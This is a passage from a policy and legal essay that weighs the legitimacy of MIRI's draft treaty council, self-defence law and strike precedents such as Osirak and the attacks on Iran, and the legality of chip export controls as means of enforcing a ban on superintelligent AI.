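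The political theorists Eva Erman and Markus Furendal set a stricter standard in *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (2022). They argue that people usually judge AI governance by its outcomes and neglect the decision-making process. On their view, political legitimacy requires at least a democratic minimum, and much existing global AI governance falls short of it. The enforcers' case is almost entirely about outcomes, so if Erman and Furendal are right, a council of two governments could prevent human extinction and still lack political legitimacy.

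Their standard may be too demanding, because many of the governments that would have to join are not democracies. Buchanan and Keohane's standard is easier to meet, so a design that fails it has a more serious problem.

### How MIRI's council would vote

Under Article III of MIRI's draft treaty, all "proactive" decisions of the Executive Council need consensus between its two founding members, the United States and China. Each can also veto decisions by the coalition's technical body. The council appoints and can recall that body's Director-General. The council may also invite other governments to join a discussion and see sensitive information, but they get no vote.

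The founders also have power over laboratories in other countries. Under Article IV, any training run large enough to need approval must have written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site, and either side can refuse. An Indian company training a medium-sized model would need permission from both governments, while India would have no matching right to approve a run in California.

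Article XIV lets the council amend the treaty for all members. The council must circulate a proposed amendment with an explanation and consider other members' recommendations, but it need not adopt them. The amendment takes effect once the council agrees. Scher and colleagues write in their commentary that major revisions "require substantial support from the parties", but the article requires only the council's support. Amending the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires approval from a majority of its members, including all the nuclear powers that belong to it, and an amendment binds only the states that ratify it.

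There is a case for concentrating power like this. Scher and colleagues think that the treaty can be adapted faster if fewer governments must agree, and that no agreement would work without the United States and China. They also leave the council's membership open to negotiation and expect that other powerful states may join. The council's members would pay for the coalition's regular budget, so countries without a vote would at least not have to fund it.

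### What the draft meets and what it fails

The draft probably does best on comparative benefit. If the danger is as great as MIRI believes, a working ban led by two governments would be far better than no ban. But Buchanan and Keohane's test compares an institution with its feasible alternatives, which here include a somewhat larger council. The two-member version passes only if adding members would make the ban much less effective or keep a founder from joining.

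The draft treaty's text is acceptable on human rights, but as Scher and colleagues admit, a government could abuse the power to centralise computing, monitor training and track researchers. They reply that the present course is worse, because a private company could end up with superintelligence controlled by perhaps one to ten people. That comparison between the ban and a successful race is fair, but it does little to protect a researcher whose government uses the treaty as a reason to follow her, so the draft would need privacy rules that an outside body could enforce.

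It does worst on consent. Democracies could consent by joining, though some would do so under pressure. But consent has to continue, and a democracy that came to oppose the council's amendments could not vote them down, and could leave only by giving up its large chip clusters. Requiring two-thirds of the members, including both founders, to ratify an amendment would largely fix this. Ratification takes time, but the Director-General could still tighten the limits for thirty days in an emergency.

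The review of military strikes is the weakest part of the design, because a founder could block a finding against itself if such a finding counts as a "proactive" decision. Nothing in Articles III, XI or XII requires an attacker to recuse itself. Even if the council condemned a strike, Article XI would only let it demand more monitoring, take away AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend further Protective Actions. None of these measures compensates the owners of destroyed property or the families of people killed.

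Scher and colleagues borrowed much of their dispute procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which contains a better rule. When the Convention's Executive Council votes on whether to block a surprise inspection, neither the requesting country nor the country to be inspected may take part. The UN Charter similarly requires parties to a dispute to abstain from votes on its peaceful settlement.

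A recusal rule would not be enough in a council of two. If the United States bombed a site and then stepped aside, China alone would decide whether the bombing was justified. China might judge too harshly, or too leniently if the two had traded favours. The council needs either more members, so that recusal can work, or a separate panel whose members neither founder can dismiss. The panel should hear complaints from non-parties and be able to order compensation, as Buchanan and Keohane proposed for preventive war.

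The draft does better on transparency. An attacker must publish its reasons, whistleblowers get protection, and the council must invite all members to a conference every three years. These rules let outsiders find out what the council has done but give them little power to change it. Scher and colleagues say they modelled the council on the IAEA's Board of Governors, which has 35 members from every region of the world, none with a veto.

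The founders could keep some of their special powers in a larger council. Each could still veto any loosening of the limits on training, since a mistake there could be fatal, while a majority of the wider council would decide whether to keep a tighter limit beyond thirty days. Washington and Beijing would still have more power than anyone else, but they could no longer tighten the rules for other countries without those countries' help.

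### Who decides when the ban ends

An institution that bans something temporarily also needs a fair way to end the ban. MIRI's draft has unlimited duration and requires consensus for changes, so either of its two founders could keep the ban in force worldwide after everyone else had concluded that the danger was over. The two could also agree to lift it even if everyone else still thought the danger was real.

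Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines this problem for a treaty among China and the NATO countries. He surveys earlier agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment, and finds none that specifies conditions for ending the whole treaty. They mostly deal with a state that wants to leave early. He recommends a fixed initial period, during which a new organisation would work out what would make further AI development safe and states could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances.

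This helps states that fear a permanent lock-in, because they would know from the start that somebody must eventually justify keeping the limit. But if a council of experts ran the new organisation, Finke points out, governments might disagree with it about which risks matter or how cautious to be, and would see its power as a limit on their sovereignty. Companies would also spend heavily to satisfy whatever condition the experts set, whether or not that made AI safer. Having the expert council advise a broadly based political one would ease the conflict with governments, but it would not change how companies behave.

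Finke would also let a state leave after four months' notice, whereas MIRI would require twelve. He bases the four months on how quickly a country outside the treaty could build a large data centre and catch up. The shorter period would make continued membership better evidence of consent, but it would give the other members less time to respond if a state left in order to race.

### Proposals made in 2026

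Several international lawyers and scholars argued for shared institutions in 2026, though most were thinking of regulation rather than military enforcement. Chesterman and Hall (2026), a legal scholar and a computer scientist, called for an international AI agency in July, a few days after Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed a "simple framework" built around an American-led forum. Chesterman and Hall thought the technology too important to leave to a handful of companies or powerful states, an objection that applies to MIRI's council as well as to Altman's forum.

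A post on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, described a hypothetical World AI Cooperation Organization with real authority, based on China's 2025 proposal. Under a treaty, it would harmonise safety standards, monitor compliance and help transfer technology to other countries. The organisation founded in Shanghai has the same name but a much milder purpose. The hypothetical body's monitoring would help an enforcer, because an accusation from a treaty body would be more credible than one from a rival's intelligence service.

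In September, Koh and Walton (2026) argued in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* that technology executives' warnings require urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) maintain that governments can constrain the development and deployment of advanced AI in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audit. If so, this would help with the hardest part of Buchanan and Keohane's scheme, because a commission investigating a strike could consult audits made before it instead of relying on the attacker's account.

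Urgent action and international inclusion can be compatible, at least in principle. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, urges governments to act now instead of waiting for "another warning shot" in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026). *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which he drafted with Akash Wasil, proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. It cited an earlier plan for an international organisation that would oversee such a moratorium and share the benefits of safe systems around the world.

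The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, have agreed to far less than shared enforcement. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) observes that their new dialogue and incident channel have no means of enforcement or verification. It classes them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals less likely to misread each other. The article also quotes Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins", which suggests he is unlikely to submit American air strikes to foreign review.

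### Too slow, or blocked by a veto

Enforcers object that a dangerous training run could finish before a committee reached a decision. The draft treaty's dispute procedure gives a member 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to explain itself, while the imagined site could pass the upper training limit in half a day.

This is a good objection to requiring advance approval for every strike, but it does not apply to review afterwards, because that would not delay a strike. An institution could require approval in ordinary cases and let a member act first in a real emergency. The member would then have to report the strike at once and prove that there had been no time to ask. Article 51 of the UN Charter already requires states to report acts of self-defence to the Security Council immediately.

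Emergencies should also be rare, because assembling such a site takes months, and the institution could hear evidence during that time. International bodies can move quickly when their members agree. The Security Council condemned Iraq's invasion of Kuwait on the day it happened, 2 August 1990.

Creating the institution takes longer than using it. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) warns that rapid progress towards global AI governance may become politically feasible only in a crisis. A crisis would be a bad time to negotiate over seats and appeal procedures, because frightened governments would probably accept whatever the strongest of them had ready. Weaker states therefore have reason to work out their terms beforehand, as MIRI has done with its own draft.

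The veto is a more serious difficulty than speed. The UN has one way around it, the Uniting for Peace resolution of 1950, under which the General Assembly can recommend collective action, including force, when disagreement among the permanent members prevents the Security Council from acting. But such a recommendation is not binding, and many lawyers doubt that it can make an otherwise illegal attack lawful. A new institution could do without vetoes, but the United States and China might then refuse to join it, as the Soviet Union refused in 1946.

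Defenders of shared institutions can answer that no vote would force a nuclear power to shut down its laboratories anyway. But outside members could restrain the two leaders in their dealings with other countries and settle accusations between them. If America accuses China of cheating, neither has much reason to accept the other's verdict, and a panel drawn from other countries might be the only one both could accept. The Soviet Union had no such panel in 1946, when the other side held nearly every vote. An AI institution would have a better chance if neither leader could count on a majority.

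The institution might hear the evidence and refuse to authorise an attack, while the coalition still believes that everyone will die. Scher and colleagues concede that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its survival requires. A coalition that attacked anyway would be enforcing its own judgement, without the institution's authority. Under a scheme like Buchanan and Keohane's, it would still have to admit the investigators and pay if they found against it.

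## Whether a distant and uncertain danger can justify force

A coalition that bombed a data centre on its own judgement would almost certainly call the bombing self-defence. Self-defence is the only exception to the UN Charter's ban on force that needs neither the target's consent nor the Security Council's approval. The members of Scher and colleagues' draft treaty invoke it in Article XII, citing Article 51 of the Charter, and add that the scale and speed of the danger may require "pre-emptive actions". This argument is valid only if self-defence covers a danger that has not yet appeared and may never appear.

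### What Article 51 permits

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves every state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council has taken the necessary measures. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice held that only the gravest uses of force count as armed attacks, which excludes minor border incidents and the supply of weapons to rebels. Governments and lawyers disagree about whether a state may ever strike first.

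On a strict reading of the right of self-defence, a state may not use force until an attack has begun. Uganda's delegate, Olara Otunnu, took this position after Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. According to the record of the UN Security Council's *2282nd Meeting* (1981), he said that merely having a nuclear research centre could not be an armed attack, and that he recalled no occasion on which the Council had accepted a plea of self-defence when no armed attack had occurred.

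On the imminence reading, a state may also use pre-emptive force, meaning force against an attack that is about to happen. The usual test comes from a dispute between Britain and the United States. In December 1837 British forces crossed the Niagara River from Canada and set fire to the *Caroline*, an American steamer that was supplying Canadian rebels. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, later told the British that they had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". He added that even a necessary response must not be excessive. In 1842 the British envoy, Lord Ashburton, accepted the test but maintained that the raid had met it.

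The preventive reading also permits force against a danger that may arise later. The Bush administration adopted a version of this view in 2002, claiming a right to act even if the time and place of an enemy's attack remained uncertain. Few other governments have followed. In 2004 a panel of senior figures advising the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, accepted force against imminent attacks but told states that feared a more distant danger to take their evidence to the Security Council. The panel reasoned that allowing one state to act alone against such a danger would allow every state to do so.

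The International Court of Justice has not settled the matter. In Nicaragua, it expressly left open whether a state may respond to an imminent attack. In the 2005 Congo case, it held that Article 51 does not allow a state to use force to protect "perceived security interests" beyond the article's limits. That holding makes it hard to argue in court that the article permits preventive force.

### Chips, training and release

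Buying fifty thousand chips is not an attack, so only the preventive reading could justify a strike at the time of purchase. The coalition would have to argue that the chips will lead to a training run, the run to superintelligence, and superintelligence to catastrophe, even though the buyer could still change its plans. It would also have the obvious milder option of stopping the sale.

A training run comes closer to meeting the *Caroline* test because there is little time to act. The site in the opening case could pass the draft treaty's upper limit in half a day. But the test concerns an imminent attack, and finishing a training run is not an attack. Someone would still have to use the model as a weapon, or the model would have to escape control and do harm on its own.

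The coalition also could not say when the danger begins. Scher and colleagues admit that the field has no reliable way to predict when AI systems will become dangerous, and Barnett thinks it may be impossible to know when governments have passed the "point of no return". They argue that this uncertainty makes stopping early a sensible policy. But it weakens a legal claim that the threat is imminent, because a state that cannot tell when a threat will arrive can hardly prove that it will arrive soon.

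The law is much clearer after a model is released. If a government used its model to crash another country's power grid and thousands of people died, most lawyers would probably call that an armed attack, and the victim could respond under any of the three readings. But that is too late for the enforcers. Barnett notes that the files of the largest openly available models total about one terabyte, small enough to copy onto a portable drive. He classes both developing and releasing a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse.

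Force is therefore most useful before anyone can show that an attack is imminent. Some governments have tried to narrow this gap by treating a state's last chance to act as part of imminence. In 2017 Britain's attorney general, Jeremy Wright, endorsed a list of factors that includes how probable an attack is, how much harm it would do, and whether there will be another opportunity to stop it. The coalition could make a strong case on harm and on the lack of another opportunity, but a weak one on probability, because the other side denies that there will be any attack. The list was also written to address threats from terrorist groups, which usually have a record of attacks and a declared wish to commit more.

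Self-defence presupposes an attacker, so it is also hard to invoke against the enforcers' greatest fear, loss of control. If a government builds a system that escapes and kills everyone, itself included, it has caused an accident. A coalition that fears such an accident has a better argument under the separate plea of necessity, though that plea almost certainly cannot excuse an air raid. The fear that the target will use superintelligence to conquer its neighbours fits Article 51 better, but the coalition must then show that this government intends to attack.

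### How the draft treaty uses the word "imminently"

Article XII borrows the language of the imminence reading but applies it to the project rather than the danger. It applies when a state "imminently intends to conduct activities aimed at developing or deploying" superintelligence. The clause would cover a government that planned to start a forbidden training run next week, even if nobody expected the finished model to threaten anyone for years. In ordinary legal terms, the strike it permits is preventive.

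The draft's presumption that anyone who exceeds the training limits is seeking superintelligence weakens the legal case for force. DeepSeek-R1 exceeded the upper limit and was not superintelligent. A low limit is a reasonable safety margin in a treaty, where members can agree to treat a harmless run as a violation. But the *Caroline* test requires a real threat, and the coalition could not meet it by showing that the target had exceeded a limit set well below the dangerous level.

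Scher and colleagues could answer that the drafters of the UN Charter did not know about superintelligence in 1945, and cannot have intended a rule that makes humanity wait for its own extinction. Israel made a similar argument about nuclear weapons in 1981, and the Security Council's response is the best evidence of how governments receive such arguments.

### Osirak, 1981

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's French-supplied Osirak reactor, outside Baghdad. The raid killed several Iraqis and a French technician. Israel told the UN Security Council that it had exercised its "inherent and natural right of self-defense" and that this was well within the meaning of Article 51 of the UN Charter. It also said that it had to act before the reactor started up, because bombing it afterwards could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad. The enforcers' case for striking before an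 AI training run ends has the same structure.

Ireland's delegate, Noel Dorr, rejected Israel's claim that it had struck Iraq in self-defence at the UN Security Council's *2283rd Meeting* (1981). The claim assumed that Iraq would secretly build a bomb within three to five years and would then use it against Israel. Dorr thought many people would find the second assumption improbable, since a bomb dropped on Israel would also kill Arabs in the West Bank, Jordan and Lebanon. Even if both assumptions were sound, he said, Israel was claiming self-defence against "all possible future dangers, subjectively assessed". Iraq could use the same reasoning to justify bombing Israel, which many people believed already had nuclear weapons.

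The coalition's argument about a data centre has at least as many steps, and outsiders could check fewer of them. Sigvard Eklund, the head of the IAEA, told the UN Security Council's *2288th Meeting* (1981) that his inspectors had counted all of Iraq's nuclear fuel in January. He said Osirak could have produced enough plutonium for roughly one bomb a year, but only if the Iraqis had surrounded its core with extra uranium, which an inspector would have seen on an ordinary visit. Nobody can yet inspect a half-trained model and predict with similar confidence what it will be able to do.

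The UN Security Council adopted *Resolution 487* on 19 June 1981. It "strongly" condemned Israel's attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter, called on Israel to refrain from further attacks, and declared that Iraq was entitled to "appropriate redress". The Council's voting record shows that all fifteen members, including the United States, voted in favour.

In paragraph 4 the Council recognised that Iraq and all other states, especially developing countries, had an "inalienable sovereign right" to run peaceful programmes in nuclear and other technology. Governments that fear exclusion from AI could cite this as a strong precedent, but it has limits. The programmes must be consistent with preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, and the Council had noted that Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections. A country that built a huge data centre and admitted no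 inspectors could not claim to be in Iraq's position. It could still cite Dorr, who regretted that Israel had stayed out of the treaty but said it had the right to do so because joining was voluntary.

The condemnation had few consequences for Israel, which never paid the redress. Uganda asked for sanctions, but Dorr doubted they would be wise. The American delegate, Jeane Kirkpatrick, said that Washington would approve nothing that harmed Israel's basic interests. She condemned the raid because Israel had not exhausted diplomacy, but quoted President Reagan's view that Israel "might have sincerely believed it was a defensive move".

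The raid set back Iraq's route to plutonium, but it also seems to have led Saddam Hussein to start a weapons programme. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Iraq had been drifting towards a nuclear option without a firm plan, and that the attack triggered a secret effort to build a bomb. By one widely quoted estimate, the programme grew from 400 scientists to 7,000, and its budget from $400 million to $10 billion. Ten years later Iraq was close to being able to make a weapon, and it took the 1991 Gulf War and years of inspections to end the effort.

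Defenders of the raid reply that with a working reactor Saddam might have had a bomb when he invaded Kuwait in 1990. Dick Cheney, the American defence secretary during the Gulf War, later thanked the Israeli air force commander who had planned the raid. We can't know which side is right, but a coalition that destroyed one data centre would face a similar risk. Saddam's scientists needed large industrial plants, while a government that had lost a data centre could respond by spreading its chips among many smaller sites.

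### Iraq, Syria and Iran

Before the United States and Britain invaded Iraq in March 2003, the public argument was about weapons of mass destruction, and American officials spent months defending the idea of preventive war. But in their letters to the Security Council, the two governments argued mainly from its earlier resolutions, saying that Iraq's failure to disarm had revived the Council's 1990 permission to use force. The United States also mentioned defending itself.

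France, Russia, China and Germany rejected the invasion, and Annan later called it illegal. The Council never condemned it, but the invaders could have vetoed any such resolution. Shortly before the invasion, the IAEA told the Council that it had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched the country afterwards, confirmed that there had been no revival. It found no stockpiles of banned weapons and reported that Saddam had ended the nuclear programme in 1991, twelve years before the invaders went to war to stop it.

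Israel's 2007 strike on Syria is the best example for those who favor enforcement by force. On 6 September Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in the desert near the Euphrates. Israel offered no legal justification and did not publicly admit the attack until 2018. Syria denied that the building had been a reactor and cleared the ruins, but in 2011 the IAEA concluded that it very likely had been one. Apart from North Korea, hardly any government condemned the raid, and the Security Council did nothing. Syria is not known to have rebuilt the reactor, and the Islamic State later overran the region where it had stood. The intelligence was apparently good, the target was isolated, and no war followed.

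In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites and killed several of its scientists and commanders. It called the operation pre-emptive and said that Iran was close to a bomb. The United States joined nine days later and told the Security Council that it was acting in collective self-defence, that is, helping Israel defend itself. The day before the first strikes, the IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its inspection obligations, so Iran's compliance record was worse than Iraq's in 1981.

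The G7, a group of rich democracies, affirmed Israel's right to defend itself, while the BRICS leaders condemned the strikes on Iran as a violation of international law. The website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies cites the American strike as a precedent for enforcing an AI treaty. However, although the bombing badly damaged Iran's enrichment plants, Tehran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA, whose inspectors could no longer verify the whereabouts of the most dangerous material, about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

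The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Benjamin Netanyahu spoke of removing an existential threat, while Donald Trump made regime change an explicit goal. The international lawyer Davit Khachatryan argues in the Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* that no exception to the ban on force applied. Washington had not asked for the Security Council's approval, and Iran was not attacking anyone. Iran had finished a round of nuclear talks two days earlier and agreed to hold more. American intelligence had reported in March 2025 that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon.

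The attack on Iran killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and a strike on a girls' school in Minab reportedly killed nearly a hundred children. Khachatryan warns that the attack may make Iran more determined to get the bomb. Britain, France and Germany called on Iran to negotiate and avoided saying whether the strikes were lawful, while Australia's prime minister supported them as a way to keep Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. Khachatryan considers this dangerous, because a rule that lets a state attack based on its own forecast of a rival's abilities has no obvious limit.

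### Acceptance or impunity

These attacks show that a powerful state or its ally can usually strike a suspected weapons programme without much punishment. There is less evidence that other governments accept a right to do so. In 1981 Israel made the clearest claim to a right to strike a danger years away, and the Security Council unanimously rejected it. In 2003 the invaders relied on old resolutions, in 2007 Israel offered no argument, and in 2025 the attackers described their strikes as pre-emption or as the defence of an ally. Governments that thought the law allowed preventive strikes would have had less reason to describe them as something else.

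The International Law Commission said in its 2018 conclusions on customary law that a state's failure to react to a practice over time may be evidence that it accepts the practice as law, provided it was able to react and the situation called for it. The silence after the Syrian raid supports the enforcers' case a little, although Israel had claimed no right that other states could accept or reject. The European response in 2026 supports it more. But many governments objected to the attacks on Iran, and an ally that depends on American protection may stay silent for reasons that have little to do with law.

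On balance, the states that attacked nuclear sites in Iraq, Syria and Iran have gone unpunished, and there are some signs that Western governments have become more tolerant of such attacks since 2025. Even if governments fully accepted these attacks, the precedent would not automatically cover an attack on a state that had not joined an AI agreement, because Iraq, Syria and Iran had all promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build nuclear weapons.

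### Walzer and Luban on striking first

The moral objection to preventive war does not depend on the UN Charter, so it applies even if saving eight billion lives matters more than obeying the Charter. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the political philosopher Michael Walzer rejects the *Caroline* test as too strict. He would let a state strike first if an enemy clearly intends to injure it and is actively preparing to do so, and if waiting would greatly increase the risk. He thinks Israel met these conditions in 1967, when Egypt had massed its army on the border and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping.

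Walzer does not allow a war merely to stop a rival from growing stronger. People in the rival country have done nothing yet to lose their right not to be attacked, and their government may never do anything that would justify an attack. An engineer who hopes to cure malaria and works at a data centre that a coalition attacks is in the same position. She does not intend to injure anyone, and if the coalition kills her, it does so because of what it thinks her work might lead to.

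Walzer's last condition helps the enforcers more, since waiting could make the danger impossible to stop. In 2002, while opposing an invasion of Iraq, he noted that some people defend the Osirak raid on the grounds that an immediate strike was the only reasonable response to a threat that was not yet imminent. A coalition could make the same argument about a training run in its final week. It would still have to show that the developer clearly intended to injure others, unless it could persuade Walzer's readers that a reckless experiment on all of humanity is morally close enough to an attack.

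In *Preventive War* (2004), the philosopher David Luban considers what would happen if every state followed the same rule on preventive war. He argues that a general permission would make wars far too common, because rivals often have some reason to fear each other and governments judge distant threats badly and in their own favour. If India is permitted to attack Pakistan for what Pakistan might do in ten years, Pakistan has a reason to attack first.

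Luban makes an exception that lets only the likely victims of a "rogue state" attack it. By this he means a militaristic country with a violent ideology, a record of violence and a growing ability to do harm. Applied to AI, the exception is both too narrow and too wide. A peaceful democracy could lose control of a superintelligent system, yet Luban's rule would forbid attacking it. If a violent dictatorship built one, every country would be a likely victim, so any of them could attack.

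### The argument that there is no second chance

The enforcers' best reply is that both philosophers wrote about dangers that humanity could survive. A country that wrongly trusts a neighbour and is invaded may fight back, find allies and eventually recover. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that people could no more control a hostile superintelligence than small children could control an adult, so the only chance to stop it would come before it reached that level. The success of nuclear deterrence is not reassuring, because a government that acquires a bomb still has to decide to use it, and even North Korea has held back. A superintelligent system might do harm without its owner deciding to use it that way.

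This does show that "wait and see" is a bad general rule for superintelligence, but early action need not be violent. When a country is still ordering chips, the coalition can send inspectors, offer access to its own computers or refuse to sell the chips. Scher and colleagues say that if existing chips and the factories that make them were taken out of service, a country might need a decade or more to build what superintelligence requires. They would rather keep the chips and monitor them, so that people can go on using today's AI. That may be a sensible trade, but it leaves less time for measures short of bombing, and the people who would be bombed did not choose it.

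War can also cause irreversible harm. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking the other over an activity that looks harmless, since both have nuclear weapons. But they think either might take the risk if the other's leading systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves. The argument about irreversible harm would then apply both to attacking and to holding back, and whoever decided would have to compare the chances of the two catastrophes.

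### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented, except for the world's population. Suppose intelligence agencies suspect 20 foreign AI projects, one of which is actually dangerous. They have a 90 percent chance of flagging a dangerous project and a 20 percent chance of flagging a harmless one. Such errors are plausible because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count aircraft or missiles, and experts' assessments are often wrong.

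If the coalition bombs every project its agencies flag, it can expect to hit 0.9 dangerous projects and 3.8 harmless ones, so about 81 percent of its strikes would destroy something harmless. Although the agencies flag nine in ten dangerous projects, most of their alarms are false because most of the suspected projects are harmless.

Now suppose the dangerous project has a 10 percent chance of killing all 8.2 billion people, an expected toll of 820 million, and that a strike ends it for good. Since the agencies find the project 90 percent of the time, the strikes avert 738 million expected deaths. But each strike might start a war that kills a billion people. With 4.7 strikes, the expected deaths from war equal the expected deaths averted if each strike has a 15.7 percent chance of starting such a war. If the risks are independent, a campaign at that break-even point would have about a 55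 percent chance of starting at least one.

The result changes enormously with the chance of extinction:

| Chance that the dangerous project kills everyone | Expected deaths averted | Chance of war per strike at which the strikes break even |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7.38 million | 0.16% |
| 1% | 73.8 million | 1.6% |
| 10% | 738 million | 15.7% |
| 50% | 3.69 billion | 78.5% |
| 95% | 7.01 billion | above 100% |

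In the last row, the coalition should attack even if every strike is certain to start a war that kills a billion people. Anyone as sure of disaster as Yudkowsky and Soares should reach that conclusion if only deaths count. In the first row, a 1 percent chance of war per strike makes the campaign several times deadlier than the danger it is meant to prevent.

Better intelligence would help much less than agreement about the danger. If the agencies cut their false alarms from 20 percent to 2 percent, the coalition would expect to launch 1.28 strikes, and the break-even chance of war in the 10 percent case would rise nearly fourfold, from 15.7 to 58 percent. Raising the estimated chance of extinction from 0.1 percent to 10 percent increases the break-even chance a hundredfold.

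But the coalition and its target disagree about the chance of extinction, and neither can prove its estimate. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that AI systems seeking power pose a large risk to humanity's survival or that they pose none. Two governments could read her review carefully and still put the risk at 0.1 percent and 10 percent. If the coalition strikes, it makes the target's people bear the consequences of an estimate they had reason to doubt, which is what Dorr meant by dangers "subjectively assessed".

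The example also assumes that bombing a project ends it permanently, although Iraq's effort grew after Osirak. If half of the dangerous projects resumed in secret, the benefit would fall by half. The example also gives almost no weight to the people killed at the 3.8 harmless sites. At 200 deaths a site, the strikes would kill 760 people who had threatened nobody, and Walzer would object to their deaths even if the calculation favoured the coalition.

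The risk of war also depends on the target. Against a nuclear power it might be 20 percent per strike, and the coalition would need to put the chance of extinction at 12.7 percent or more to justify striking. Against a small country without powerful allies it might be 0.1 percent, and a chance of extinction of about 0.06 percent would be enough. A coalition that followed this arithmetic would therefore bomb weak countries on slight suspicion and leave strong ones alone, although the strong ones are much more likely to build superintelligence.

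## Whether withholding chips and models needs the consent of those denied them

A coalition that uses no military force can give the government in the opening case a much simpler answer. Nobody has a right to be sold chips, so refusing to sell them needs nobody's consent.

That is largely true, but the seller isn't always the one refusing. Nvidia would gladly sell to almost anyone. When its best chips don't reach China, the American government has forbidden the sale. A government needs authority over the seller to do that. The United States has it over American companies, but it is much less clear that it has any over Dutch or Taiwanese ones.

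The reply must also account for sellers who have no competitors. The philosopher Robert Nozick, a strong defender of property rights, argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that the owner of the only water hole in a desert may not charge whatever he likes. But he thought a researcher who invents a drug may refuse to sell it, because the refusal leaves other people no worse off than if the researcher had never invented it. Advanced chips are more like the drug than the water hole, which helps the coalition's case. However, the argument fails if the researcher also stops everyone else from making the drug.

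### The embargo on Nicaragua

The Nicaragua judgment, which weakens the enforcers' case for using force, supports them on withholding trade. The United States cut off economic aid to Nicaragua in 1981, reduced the quota for Nicaraguan sugar by 90 percent and, on 1 May 1985, banned all trade with the country. Nicaragua's lawyers admitted that some of these steps were lawful individually, but argued unsuccessfully that together they violated the principle of non-intervention, which forbids one state to coerce another over matters the other may decide freely.

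In paragraph 245, the International Court of Justice said it was "unable to regard" this economic pressure as a breach of the customary principle of non-intervention. It gave no reasons, so nobody knows how much pressure would have been a breach. But refusing to sell one kind of chip is far milder than the embargo on all trade, so if the embargo was not unlawful intervention, the refusal is very unlikely to be.

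But the International Court of Justice did find, by twelve votes to three, that the embargo broke a treaty of friendship and commerce that the United States and Nicaragua had signed in 1956. The United States was free under general international law to stop trading with Nicaragua, but it had promised in the treaty not to.

Most countries have since made a similar promise to one another. Article XI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which the Court set aside in paragraph 245, bans most export prohibitions between members of the World Trade Organization. China invoked the organisation's rules in a December 2022 complaint about American chip controls. The agreement has an exception for essential security interests, and Washington maintains that the organisation cannot review its use of that exception. A panel rejected that view in a 2019 case between Ukraine and Russia, so a coalition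 could not count on Washington's view prevailing. The claim that nobody has a right to be sold chips is therefore true between members only if the security exception applies.

The measures in paragraph 244 also concerned America's own money and trade. Nicaragua had complained elsewhere that the United States used its influence at two development banks to block loans, which comes closer to stopping others from dealing with Nicaragua. The Court did not mention those loans there, and its ruling gives little guidance on whether a state may make third parties join its embargo.

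### What the General Assembly has voted for

Most members of the United Nations want a stricter rule. In December 2025 the General Assembly voted 127 to 14, with 38 abstentions, to urge governments to eliminate economic measures against developing countries that UN bodies had not authorised or that were inconsistent with international law (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts Texts of Its Third, Second, Sixth Committees*). That June it had voted 116 to 51, with 6 abstentions, to make 4 December an annual day against such measures (United Nations, *General Assembly Proclaims 4 December International Day against Unilateral Coercive Measures*).

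The resolutions are recommendations. If the December resolution were binding, a chip embargo imposed to make a government give up its AI project would need the UN's approval. States do not act as though bound by the resolutions. China, which supports them, announced in October 2025 that foreign companies would need its permission to export many products containing even traces of Chinese rare earths. It suspended the rule a month later after a deal with Washington.

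The resolutions are better evidence about legitimacy in Buchanan and Keohane's sociological sense, since they show that about two-thirds of the UN's members do not accept that a powerful state may use its economic power to discipline a poorer one whenever it likes.

Even more states object when sanctions reach companies in third countries. In October 2025 the General Assembly voted 165 to 7 to call on Washington to end its embargo on Cuba. UN News' *Amid shifting alliances, General Assembly demands end to US embargo on Cuba* (2025) describes the vote as a sign of disapproval of coercive measures "with extraterritorial effects". The resolution particularly criticizes the Helms-Burton Act of 1996, which lets Americans sue foreign companies that use property Cuba confiscated. Many of America's allies accept its right to stop buying Cuban sugar but object when it punishes their own companies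 for trading with Cuba.

### How American rules reach foreign factories

American chip controls raise the same objection. Under the foreign direct product rule, American export law covers certain goods made abroad if they are the direct product of American technology or software, or if a factory made them with equipment that is itself such a product. TSMC makes chips in Taiwan, some of them for Chinese customers, and the rule can cover those chips even if they never pass through the United States, because TSMC's factories use American tools. In 2020 the United States applied the rule to chips for the Chinese company Huawei, and TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September. In October 2022 the United States extended the method to advanced AI chips bound for China.

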